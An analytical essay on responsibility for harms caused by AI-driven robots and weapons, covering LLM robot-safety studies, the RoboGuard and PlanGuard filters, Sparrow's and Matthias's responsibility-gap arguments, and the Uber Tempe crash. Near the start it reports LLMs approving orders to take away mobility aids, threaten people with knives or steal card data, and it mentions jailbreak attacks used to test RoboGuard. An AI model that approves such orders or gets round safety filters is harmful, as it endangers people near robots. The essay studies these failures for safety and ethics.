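Some users will want a robot to hurt or cheat somebody. Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham studied such orders in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). They based the orders on earlier research and on FBI reports about abuse with technology, such as stalking with tracking tags. They also tested whether models treat people differently when given personal details such as gender, nationality or religion. These tests included choosing how close to stand to somebody, what facial expression to show and whom to rescue.

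King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one order that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent, or steal credit card information. One model proposed that a robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

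People who depend on mobility aids told researchers that losing one is like having a leg broken. Taking away a cane doesn't injure anyone until its owner tries to stand up, so a model might not classify it as harm, even if its instructions forbid harming people. Lindahl (2025) quotes Hundt's point that many steps can separate a robot's action from its consequences.

The study has limits as evidence about current robots. The models gave verdicts in text, and "feasible" is a weaker verdict than "acceptable". A robot with an arm can wave a knife, so calling that order feasible is dangerous only if the surrounding software lets every feasible order go ahead. The models are also old. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in an AI security company's database, lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B among them. The universities' announcements don't identify which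 model approved which order, and the models of 2026 may answer differently.

### Translating a rule for one scene

A designer can put a logical filter behind the planning model instead of trusting that model to keep the rules. Arkin's programmers had to write their filter's formulas by hand. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a filter in which a second AI model writes the formulas for each scene.

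The designer gives this second model the rules in plain language and a description of what the robot can do. During operation, the model also receives an up-to-date map of places and objects. It never receives the user's orders, so a malicious user can't use them to make it ignore the rules. It translates the rules one at a time into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true over time.

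Suppose that the map contains two places, a corridor called region_1 and a landing called region_2, where a woman is standing on a ladder. The designer's rule is "Don't go where you might knock somebody over." The second model works out from the map that the ladder is on the landing and writes:

G ¬goto(region_2)

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region_2. Suppose the planning model produces a plan to go to region_1 and then to region_2. A conventional program checks this plan against the formula step by step, finds that the second step breaks it, and substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula. Once the woman has climbed down and left, the map changes and a new translation can leave out this prohibition. If there are several rules, the plan must satisfy all their formulas.

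Ravichandran and colleagues tested the RoboGuard filter in simulation and on a wheeled robot, using attacks that bypass a planning model's safety training. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3% to below 2.5%, and the robot handled safe plans as well as before.

They also proved that every output of the filter satisfies the formula. But the proof doesn't cover the translation, so the result is safe only if the formula matches what the designer meant. If the map omits the ladder, or the second model predicts that there is enough room to pass it, the filter will enforce the wrong formula. A saved copy of the formula would still help investigators after an accident, because it would show how the model had translated the rule.

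Other filters also leave the final verdict to a learned model. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whole plans, because steps that look safe separately can be dangerous together, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside it. The model was right about 87% of the time, so it is useful as an additional check but still gets roughly one verdict in eight wrong.

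Zhu and colleagues use three checks, one on the task, one on each action and one on critical operations such as opening the gripper. A fast model gives each proposal a safety score, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a fixed threshold. The checks reduced harm for all six models. Four models caused no harm on the physical robot, but with only 13 tasks, this is weak evidence of a low harm rate. Somebody also has to choose the thresholds, as Arkin's commanders choose how certain a drone must be of its target.

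### What a developer can foresee from a failure rate

These tests make it easier to show that a developer could have foreseen a harm. Anyone who put one of the models tested in ASIMOV-2.0 into a robot after September 2025 could have known that it broke stated physical limits in more than a third of the test pictures. Developers can't predict from this result which robot will drop a sack on someone's foot, but on Fischer and Tognazzini's view of tracing they don't need to.

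The rate in a home may be much lower, because the researchers designed the pictures to be difficult. But even a low rate can produce many violations across many homes. If a robot breaks a stated limit once in every 1,000 orders and a household gives it 20 orders a day, there will be about seven violations a year in one home and 73,000 in 10,000 homes. If one violation in a thousand causes an injury, the developer can expect about 73 injuries a year across those homes, without knowing who will be hurt.

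A developer can expect injuries without deserving blame for them. Car manufacturers know that people will die in their cars, but few people blame them for every death. Blame also depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. If 200 extra training examples or a filter would have prevented many of the violations, a developer who knew the failure rate and used neither has little excuse.

Developers can also warn their customers about unsafe uses, and a customer who goes ahead anyway can't claim to have had no warning. The model card in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model in healthcare, transportation or any other field where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could "reasonably foreseeably" kill or injure someone or damage property.

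A family kitchen is harder to classify. Injuries there are foreseeable, as the example of the hot tea and the four-year-old shows, but it is unclear whether a kitchen is an area where safety protocols are vital. Parada writes about making robots useful in homes, so DeepMind presumably doesn't mean to exclude all homes. If kitchens are allowed, the warning does little to move responsibility for the scald from DeepMind to the robot's manufacturer.

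Not knowing the failure rate is also a poor excuse if the designer skipped the tests to avoid finding out, especially when outside researchers have published results for the same model.

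## An autonomous weapon commits a war crime: who is responsible?

Some philosophers think that knowing a highly autonomous machine's failure rate doesn't give anyone enough knowledge or control to be responsible for what the machine does. If they are right, such machines will create responsibility gaps, where serious harm is done but nobody is to blame.

Their best-known example is in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), which describes an uncrewed aircraft, directed by an AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, specifies that the bombing was not a mistake. The system identified the soldiers correctly, its orders were clear, and it had a reason for bombing them. It might have done so because guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources, or to avenge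 robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

Unlike the drone that had no label for a truck crew's white shirts, Sparrow's aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks anyway. His argument has five premises:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
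3. The officer who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.

It follows that armies may not use such weapons. Sparrow doesn't state the last premise, but he needs it because he argues by elimination. The premise is doubtful because other people test the weapon, buy it and decide when it is ready. If officials bought the aircraft after trials in which it had attacked surrendering troops, they are to blame even if the programmers had warned them and the officer never saw the results.

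### Must somebody be responsible for every death?

Sparrow gives several reasons why somebody has to be responsible. An army that kills people without anyone answering for the decision treats them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts can't discourage war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow makes an exception for accidents, which happen in every war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines have the same fault, because nobody decides whom they kill.

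These reasons don't all support the same requirement. An officer with a duty to explain the attack could give the relatives their answer whether or not she deserves blame, so the relatives need someone to be accountable more than they need someone to blame. Heavy fines for the manufacturer might discourage careless design even if the law imposed them without proof of fault. The point about respect seems to require more, but even there Sparrow writes that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", and an officer can accept responsibility for an attack she could not have predicted.

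Sparrow later made a separate argument that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply, argues that they are no different in this respect from widely accepted weapons. That is plausible for a shell fired by a crew who never see the people it kills. But the reply doesn't refute Sparrow's 2007 argument about responsibility, because the crew's commander chose where to aim the shell.

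### The programmers and the officer

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. Otherwise, he thinks they may not be responsible, for two reasons. First, if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. Second, the more the weapon learns, the more its choices reflect its experience instead of its original program, and blaming the programmers becomes like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

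The comparison with parents is weak because a weapons manufacturer, unlike a parent, can test its aircraft in a thousand simulated surrenders and refuse to release it if it fails. Even if nobody at the company could predict what the aircraft would do on a given day, somebody there still decided to release it.

The officer who deploys an autonomous weapon resembles an artillery commander, who gives the order accepting that some shells will miss their target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons of 2007 but not for more autonomous ones. The commander chooses what the artillery fires at, whereas a fully autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. He concludes that if the weapon really does this, the officer isn't responsible for the deaths that follow.

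Sparrow's reasoning would also apply if the officer sent the aircraft to stop an advancing tank column and it found and destroyed the tanks. The aircraft would have chosen those targets too, so she wouldn't be responsible for the deaths of the tank crews, although she wanted, ordered and expected them. Hardly anyone would accept that. And if the aircraft's autonomy doesn't relieve her of responsibility for the tank crews, it can't by itself relieve her of responsibility for the surrendering soldiers. The two cases differ in how far she could foresee each attack.

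Sparrow supports his view with the example of child soldiers. The adults who send children into battle don't fully control them, because children make their own decisions, but the children don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He thinks machines are likely to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Lauwaert and Oimann use almost the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. If an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, they expect most people to hold the officer responsible, because he knew that something terrible might follow and that he could no longer prevent it.

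The example doesn't settle the matter, because people may be blaming the officer for arming a child, which is wrong even if the child never fires. If the officer instead deployed a well-trained adult with a clean record, who then murdered a prisoner, most people would blame the soldier and not the officer. The aircraft case is disturbing because there is no soldier to blame.

Lauwaert and Oimann hold that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if the harm occurs. A commander can't know when an autonomous weapon will kill civilians, but she knows, or should know, that it may. On their view, it is still possible that nobody is responsible if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. The officer would be responsible if such aircraft were known to attack people who surrender, but perhaps not if nobody had thought a machine could take revenge.

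A person could also approve every attack. Sparrow agrees that this would avoid the problem for some time, but he expects armies to give it up. Air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam the radio link, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Approval can also rest on bad information. A fighter pilot may see only icons that an AI system has labelled as friend or foe. Lauwaert and Oimann describe an operator who approves a strike on the wrong man because of a manufacturing fault in the drone. They would still hold him responsible, but less so than if he had used a pistol.

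### Putting the aircraft on trial

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the remaining difficulty the "no appropriate subject of punishment objection". Sparrow considers how a court might punish a machine by docking its wages, locking it up, damaging it or destroying it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously. People would also have to feel, if it later proved innocent, that they had wronged it and owed it compensation. But an army would have to mourn such a machine like a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of using it to spare soldiers' lives.

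Sparrow needs the machine to be enough of an agent to bomb people out of revenge, but unable to suffer. These requirements are hard to combine, because a system that resents the destruction of other robots already has something close to suffering. If the revenge is only a figure of speech for some calculation, the aircraft is a program that produced a terrible result, and a person is more likely to have been negligent. Sparrow avoids some of this difficulty by leaving open how much autonomy machines can have.

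### Matthias and the loss of control

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, had introduced the term "responsibility gap" three years earlier, and his version needs no vengeful machine. As Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. She controls a machine only if she can predict what it will do and choose accordingly.
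3. Nobody can predict everything that a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
4. So there are outcomes of such machines for which it is unjust to hold anybody responsible.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. It describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

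A learning machine has no manual that reliably describes its behaviour. Matthias describes an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this delay. In another example from Matthias, a robot dog based on Sony's AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

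Matthias attributes the loss of control to changes in how people make software. A programmer who writes every instruction by hand can explain each step, and any error is hers. In an expert system, she writes facts and rules in logic and no longer determines the order in which the program uses them. But she can still read the rules, so she can find and correct a wrong one.

An artificial neural network contains no such list. Training adjusts a large table of numbers, and Matthias thought that people could find out what the network had stored only by testing it. Researchers have since learned to read some of what networks store, but far from all of it. A system that uses reinforcement learning keeps learning by trial and error while in use, so it has to make errors. The elevator may have to park on the wrong floor to learn that it is wrong. In genetic programming, one program varies and selects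 others, and no person writes the final code. If the result is also a robot or an online agent that acts out of its programmer's sight, the programmer may not hear of a fault until much later. Matthias says that the programmer has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

Given his account, explicit rules such as those in Arkin's ethical governor look like a remedy, because they can limit a machine even if nobody can predict its behaviour. If a fixed rule had stopped the dog from running near people, nobody at Sony would have had to foresee that it would gallop.

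Matthias asks for too much when he makes control depend on prediction. In a footnote, he dismisses the knowledge that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular machine won't err. But people can be responsible for risks they can't predict exactly, as a driver can be if she knows she may have an epileptic seizure. A manufacturer that knows three elevators in a hundred will perform badly can decide whether to sell them, and with what warning.

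Matthias partly concedes this, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, but he adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In that case, it is unclear why the executive's missed meeting reveals a responsibility gap and isn't just bad luck. Matthias also describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The only reason he gives for treating a learning elevator differently is that such cases are becoming more common.

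There are still limits on predicting how learning robots will behave. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examined these limits using theories of machine learning and concluded that policies on responsibility must account for them.

### If the designers wrote the rules

Defenders of written rules may feel that authorship brings the designers' responsibility back. Reconstructed as an explicit argument, which none of these philosophers gives in this form, the reasoning is:

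1. The designers wrote the machine's rules.
2. The rules fix the machine's conduct.
3. Whoever fixes a machine's conduct controls it.
4. Whoever controls a machine's conduct is responsible for it.
5. So the designers are responsible for the machine's conduct.

Designers can fix what an autonomous weapon does without controlling it in the sense that matters for blame, which requires some idea of what one is deciding. Suppose a drone's hand-written code makes it attack enemy trucks unless it detects a white flag. A truck crew with no flag tries to surrender by spreading their white shirts on the road, and the drone attacks. The rules fixed this conduct, since any drone with the same code and sensor readings would have attacked. But the designers never thought about people surrendering with white shirts, so they lacked the kind of control that blame requires. They may still be at fault because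 they ought to have asked how soldiers without flags surrender, but then they are to blame for negligence and not simply for writing the rules.

Now suppose that the drone uses a learned model, and its instructions include "Never attack people who are surrendering." This rule covers the shirts better than the code did, but it doesn't alone determine whether the drone holds fire. That also depends on how the model interprets the picture. Given the same rule, one model might treat the shirts as a surrender, while another with different training might treat them as laundry.

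The designers also trained the model, so a defender can say that the rules and the training together fix the machine's conduct. That is true, but nobody can work out from the training data what the model will do with every picture. Counting the training therefore preserves the premise that the designers fix the conduct, but makes it harder to believe that they control it, which is the problem Matthias raised.

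Designers don't always write the rules, either. Arkin took his from governments and armies, and an AI model writes RoboGuard's formulas.

Despite these objections, designers can be responsible for what they choose to put in the rules, how thoroughly they test whether the machine follows them, and what the company learns about the machine's failures before release. They can also be responsible for harms of a kind that reasonable tests would have revealed. But if they tested with all reasonable care and the drone still attacked, the fact that they wrote its rules is no reason to blame them.

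### Harm without a gap

Several philosophers accept that there may be nobody responsible and deny that this is a special problem. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare intelligent machines to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. For Simpson and Müller, a new technology has to reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. If it does, there may be nobody to blame for the remaining deaths, and they don't think this wrongs anyone.

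Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. A standard of technical feasibility may also leave the decision to the engineers. Doctors once had a similar advantage in negligence cases, but courts have moved away from relying only on medical experts to define acceptable practice.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that some harms by machines are blameless, and that for the others somebody is indirectly to blame, for example for how she designed the machine. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the supposed gap is really a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally tolerable. For Sparrow's aircraft, the question then becomes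 how often such aircraft attack people who have surrendered, and whether anyone should be flying them, rather than whom to punish.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a low risk doesn't turn a wrong into an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible if she does something wrong. But she is responsible because she is a person who can understand what she did, which isn't true of the aircraft. The comparison does apply to a designer who ignores a known fault and defends herself by citing the machine's good average. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can agree that this designer is responsible, since she would be indirectly to blame.

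A better reply for Sparrow is that he already allows for accidents, but this attack doesn't seem to be one, because he stipulated that the aircraft bombed the soldiers deliberately. For the people who built and sent the aircraft, however, the attack may have been as unexpected as a bridge collapse. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how often such attacks happen, which Sparrow's single example can't show.

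### Human-led teams and volunteers

Sven Nyholm argues that an autonomous machine acts within a collaboration that people lead, rather than alone, as when they give it a goal, watch over it and can take it out of service. Sparrow's aircraft flies by itself, but on a mission that an army planned and can cancel. This makes it harder to say that autonomy breaks the connection between the machine and its users. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that such an approach may hold individual members responsible for what their group did, even if they were neither malicious nor careless. Spreading responsibility over many people may also leave each of them thinking that somebody else is responsible. Nyholm's view helps identify the people who led the collaboration, but they may still have lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

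Other philosophers propose that someone volunteer to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of high rank could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe a "moral gambit", in which people who use a weapon knowing that it may go wrong take on responsibility for the result. Arkin's responsibility advisor, in which an operator types her name before a mission, would suit either proposal.

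Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the blank check a form of scapegoating. They also argue against the gambit, pointing out that a tourist who knows she might be mugged isn't responsible if it happens. This is a poor comparison, because the tourist risks only her own safety and the mugger can be blamed. An officer who launches an unpredictable weapon puts other people at risk, and there is no equivalent of the mugger to blame.

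But accepting blame in advance doesn't make a person deserve it, and neither does typing a name into Arkin's advisor. The volunteer has at most promised to pay or to explain, and payment may not satisfy the victims. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it, and he worries that they will look for a scapegoat. Sparrow similarly argues that holding the officer responsible would give the dead soldiers' families someone to blame but would be unjust to her. It would be less unjust if she freely chose to use the weapon, but an officer under orders often has no such choice.

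Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose settling responsibility before the machine acts. They argue that only those who can respect other people's rights, and face punishment if they don't, have a right to act freely. A machine can do neither, so it acts only because a user lends it her right, and she keeps the duties that come with it. This identifies a responsible person in advance, and they expect it to push companies towards safer machines. But they also insist that knowing something might go wrong doesn't make a person responsible for it, and a careful user could use that argument in her defence if her aircraft did something nobody could foresee.

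### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, which the bombed soldiers can illustrate:

| Gap | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | unpredictable systems, many people involved | nobody could have prevented the attack |
| Moral accountability | opaque systems, no occasion for people to explain themselves | the officer can't explain to the families why the aircraft attacked |
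| Public accountability | secret software, work passed to private companies | parliament can't find out how the software chose the target |
| Active responsibility | engineers and managers who don't see or can't meet their duties | no team thought that recognising a surrender was its job |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies created gaps in responsibility long before machines could learn, because each official contributed only a small part of a decision. Readable rules can therefore solve only some of the problem. They don't help parliament if the contractor keeps them secret, and being able to explain an attack from a log afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted it. Legal liability isn't enough either, since a rich company may find it cheaper to pay damages than to improve its product.

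Their remedy is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed into a philosophical account. The first of its two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call tracking, is that the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant reasons and facts, such as the fact that soldiers have surrendered. The second, which they call tracing, is that at least one person, somewhere between design and use, must understand what the system can and can't do and know that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Tracing here is a requirement to meet before an accident, not a way of assigning blame after one. When they apply the conditions to the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, they look beyond the operator to the company and the state.

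On this account, a person can have enough control without predicting each action. A properly trained commander who deploys a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can be to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians. If this account is right, Matthias is wrong that control requires prediction, and Sparrow's defence of the officer fails when she knew about the risk.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account doesn't help with a weapon that nobody understands well enough, but they don't claim that every machine can meet their conditions. They argue that the morally relevant features of present-day battlefields are often too hard for a machine to interpret, and they doubt that systems able to reprogram themselves can stay under meaningful control. Their practical advice for such weapons is therefore close to Sparrow's. They disagree with him about whether better training, design and organisation could make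 other autonomous weapons acceptable. A lot depends on how much understanding is "sufficient", which they leave to later work.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Sparrow writes that it is hard to take seriously the idea of holding a machine responsible. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle report an online experiment with 199 people that tested whether others find this as hard as he does. The participants read about either a repairman or an advanced repair robot at a railway switch in a coal mine. A train without brakes is carrying four miners towards a wall. If it goes onto a side track, it will kill a single miner, but the collision will slow it down and save the four.

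Some participants read that the repairman or robot diverted the train, and others read that it did not. They said whether this was morally wrong and rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved from 0 to 100. Then they judged whether the same decision would be wrong if the other agent had made it.

In an earlier study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, the single miner's death was a side effect of saving the four. In the new version it was the means of saving them. Scheutz and Malle compare the results:

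| Study and decision | Called it wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: human diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Earlier: human does not | 15% | 12 |
| Earlier: robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Earlier: robot does not | 30% | 29 |
| New: human or robot diverts the train | 36% | 41.6 |
| New: human or robot does not | 16% | 21.5 |

In the earlier experiment, participants were more likely to condemn a human for acting and a robot for doing nothing. This difference disappeared in the new experiment, so the table gives one figure for both. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people judge humans and robots alike when the killing is a means to an end. They admit that the earlier story may have been ambiguous, and that the new one's greater emphasis on saving lives could also have changed the answers.

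People in both studies assigned blame to the robot, so Sparrow's intuition isn't universal. That doesn't refute his argument, because rating a robot's blame at 40 out of 100 doesn't make it a fit target for punishment if it can't suffer. The participants may also have used "blame" partly to mean that the robot caused the death.

Such answers can't settle who deserves blame, because they change with the order of the questions. When participants judged the human repairman first, 14% thought it was wrong of him not to divert the train, compared with 35% when they had just judged a robot. The repairman had done the same thing in both cases, and the blame he deserves can't depend on which question came first.

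The findings may still help predict how the public or a jury would react to a robot's decision. They are less relevant to a war crime, because the robot in the mine faces a dilemma, while Sparrow's aircraft has a lawful alternative. Participants could also blame only the repairman or the robot, not the robot's designers or the mine's owners, so the experiment can't show whether people who blame a machine become more lenient towards the people who design or deploy it.

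## The fatal Uber crash in Tempe and the people who answered for it

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about ten in the evening, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's self-driving division was in control. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Investigators had recordings to work from, whereas Sparrow could stipulate what his hypothetical aircraft recognised and why it attacked.

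The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of crashes and recommends ways to prevent them. It doesn't assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

### The last six seconds

The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

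Herzberg was walking from left to right across the lanes ahead of the car. The NTSB's data show how the system classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none, speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
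| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

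The changes of class did so much damage because each one made the system discard the object's earlier positions. Suppose that somebody crosses a road at 4 feet per second and the system records her position every second, at 0, 4, 8 and 12 feet from the kerb. Together, these positions show that she is crossing. But if her class changes every second, the system only ever has one position, which can't show which way she is going. Uber's car kept losing its record of where Herzberg had been. Winfield's robot in Bristol had a similar fault, and switched back and forth between two rescues because it kept no record of its previous decision.

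### Decisions built into the software

Uber's designers had not programmed the system to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would therefore not have helped her by itself. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped more, because they showed an object moving steadily sideways, however the system classified it. Uber made both changes after the crash.

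The designers also defined an emergency as a situation that required very hard or very abrupt braking. In an emergency, the system first suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, unless the driver took over sooner. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. When the second was over, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

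A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the one-second delay only partly explains Herzberg's death. The car was about 73 feet from her when the system recognised the emergency. If it had braked at once, but no harder than Uber then allowed, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber introduced later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. To avoid her altogether, the system needed to predict her path in the four seconds before it recognised the emergency.

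The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had them switch off whenever its system was driving, because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which of two conflicting commands to follow. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the Volvo systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, also tested a standard Volvo on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

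### A pedestrian the company had expected

Uber knew that people crossed roads between junctions. It trained its drivers to look out for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told investigators that they had met such pedestrians while the system was driving. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there.

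Herzberg's crossing was therefore a new situation only for the software. Unlike Hart's lawmakers, who had never thought of electric toy cars, people at Uber had thought of jaywalkers. They covered jaywalking in the drivers' training but did not make adequate use of that knowledge in the code. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility, where no team regards a problem as its own.

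One Arizona statute prohibits pedestrians from crossing between junctions with traffic signals except in a marked crosswalk. Another requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, partly because people break the first rule. Uber's designers gave a goal only to pedestrians near crosswalks, in effect assuming that people would obey the first rule.

Several kinds of failure combined in this crash. The path-prediction instructions didn't cover a person crossing mid-block, and the system misclassified Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle. In the last second, the aim of avoiding a collision conflicted with that of avoiding needless hard braking, and the designers had decided in advance to prioritise avoiding needless braking for one second. As far as the record shows, the software followed its instructions throughout.

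Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm before tracing can connect her to it. That dispute matters less in the Tempe case, because people could foresee the crash in some detail. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between junctions and nearly 75% in the dark. He considered the sequence of events predictable "except for the exact time and place".

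### The driver, the engineers, the managers and the state

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down to where she had put the phone, and looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. According to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, she told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

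Her responsibility is easy to establish by tracing. Uber had trained her for three weeks and banned phones, and she had completed the route 73 times. Like Dan, who drove home drunk, she may have been unable to avoid the collision at the last moment, but only because of an earlier choice. Her choice was to use her phone, and she could have corrected it at any time by putting the phone away.

The engineers controlled the design and could have known that it discarded earlier positions and delayed braking. They could argue that an experimental system is bound to make mistakes and that Uber had put a person in the car to catch them, which is a reasonable defence for many errors. But here they were relying on Vasquez to act during the second when the system suppressed braking, and the system gave her no warning when that second began. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too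 late for anyone to do anything useful. It is hard to say how much blame any one engineer deserves, because the NTSB attributes the design to the company and names none of them.

The managers are easier to judge because they had direct evidence that drivers broke the rule on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking it, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The true number was probably higher because, although Uber had a camera on every driver, supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually did so after somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash.

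In the autumn of 2017, Uber's managers made the drivers' job harder. Each car had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. The managers gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet for the notes. This let Uber put more cars on the road, but it removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field.

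The managers could also have known from decades of research that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The better the machine works, the less they watch it, an effect that researchers call automation complacency. Tracing therefore also leads back to the managers' decisions, because they controlled the staffing and supervision, knew that drivers used phones, and had every reason to expect that a single driver would stop paying attention.

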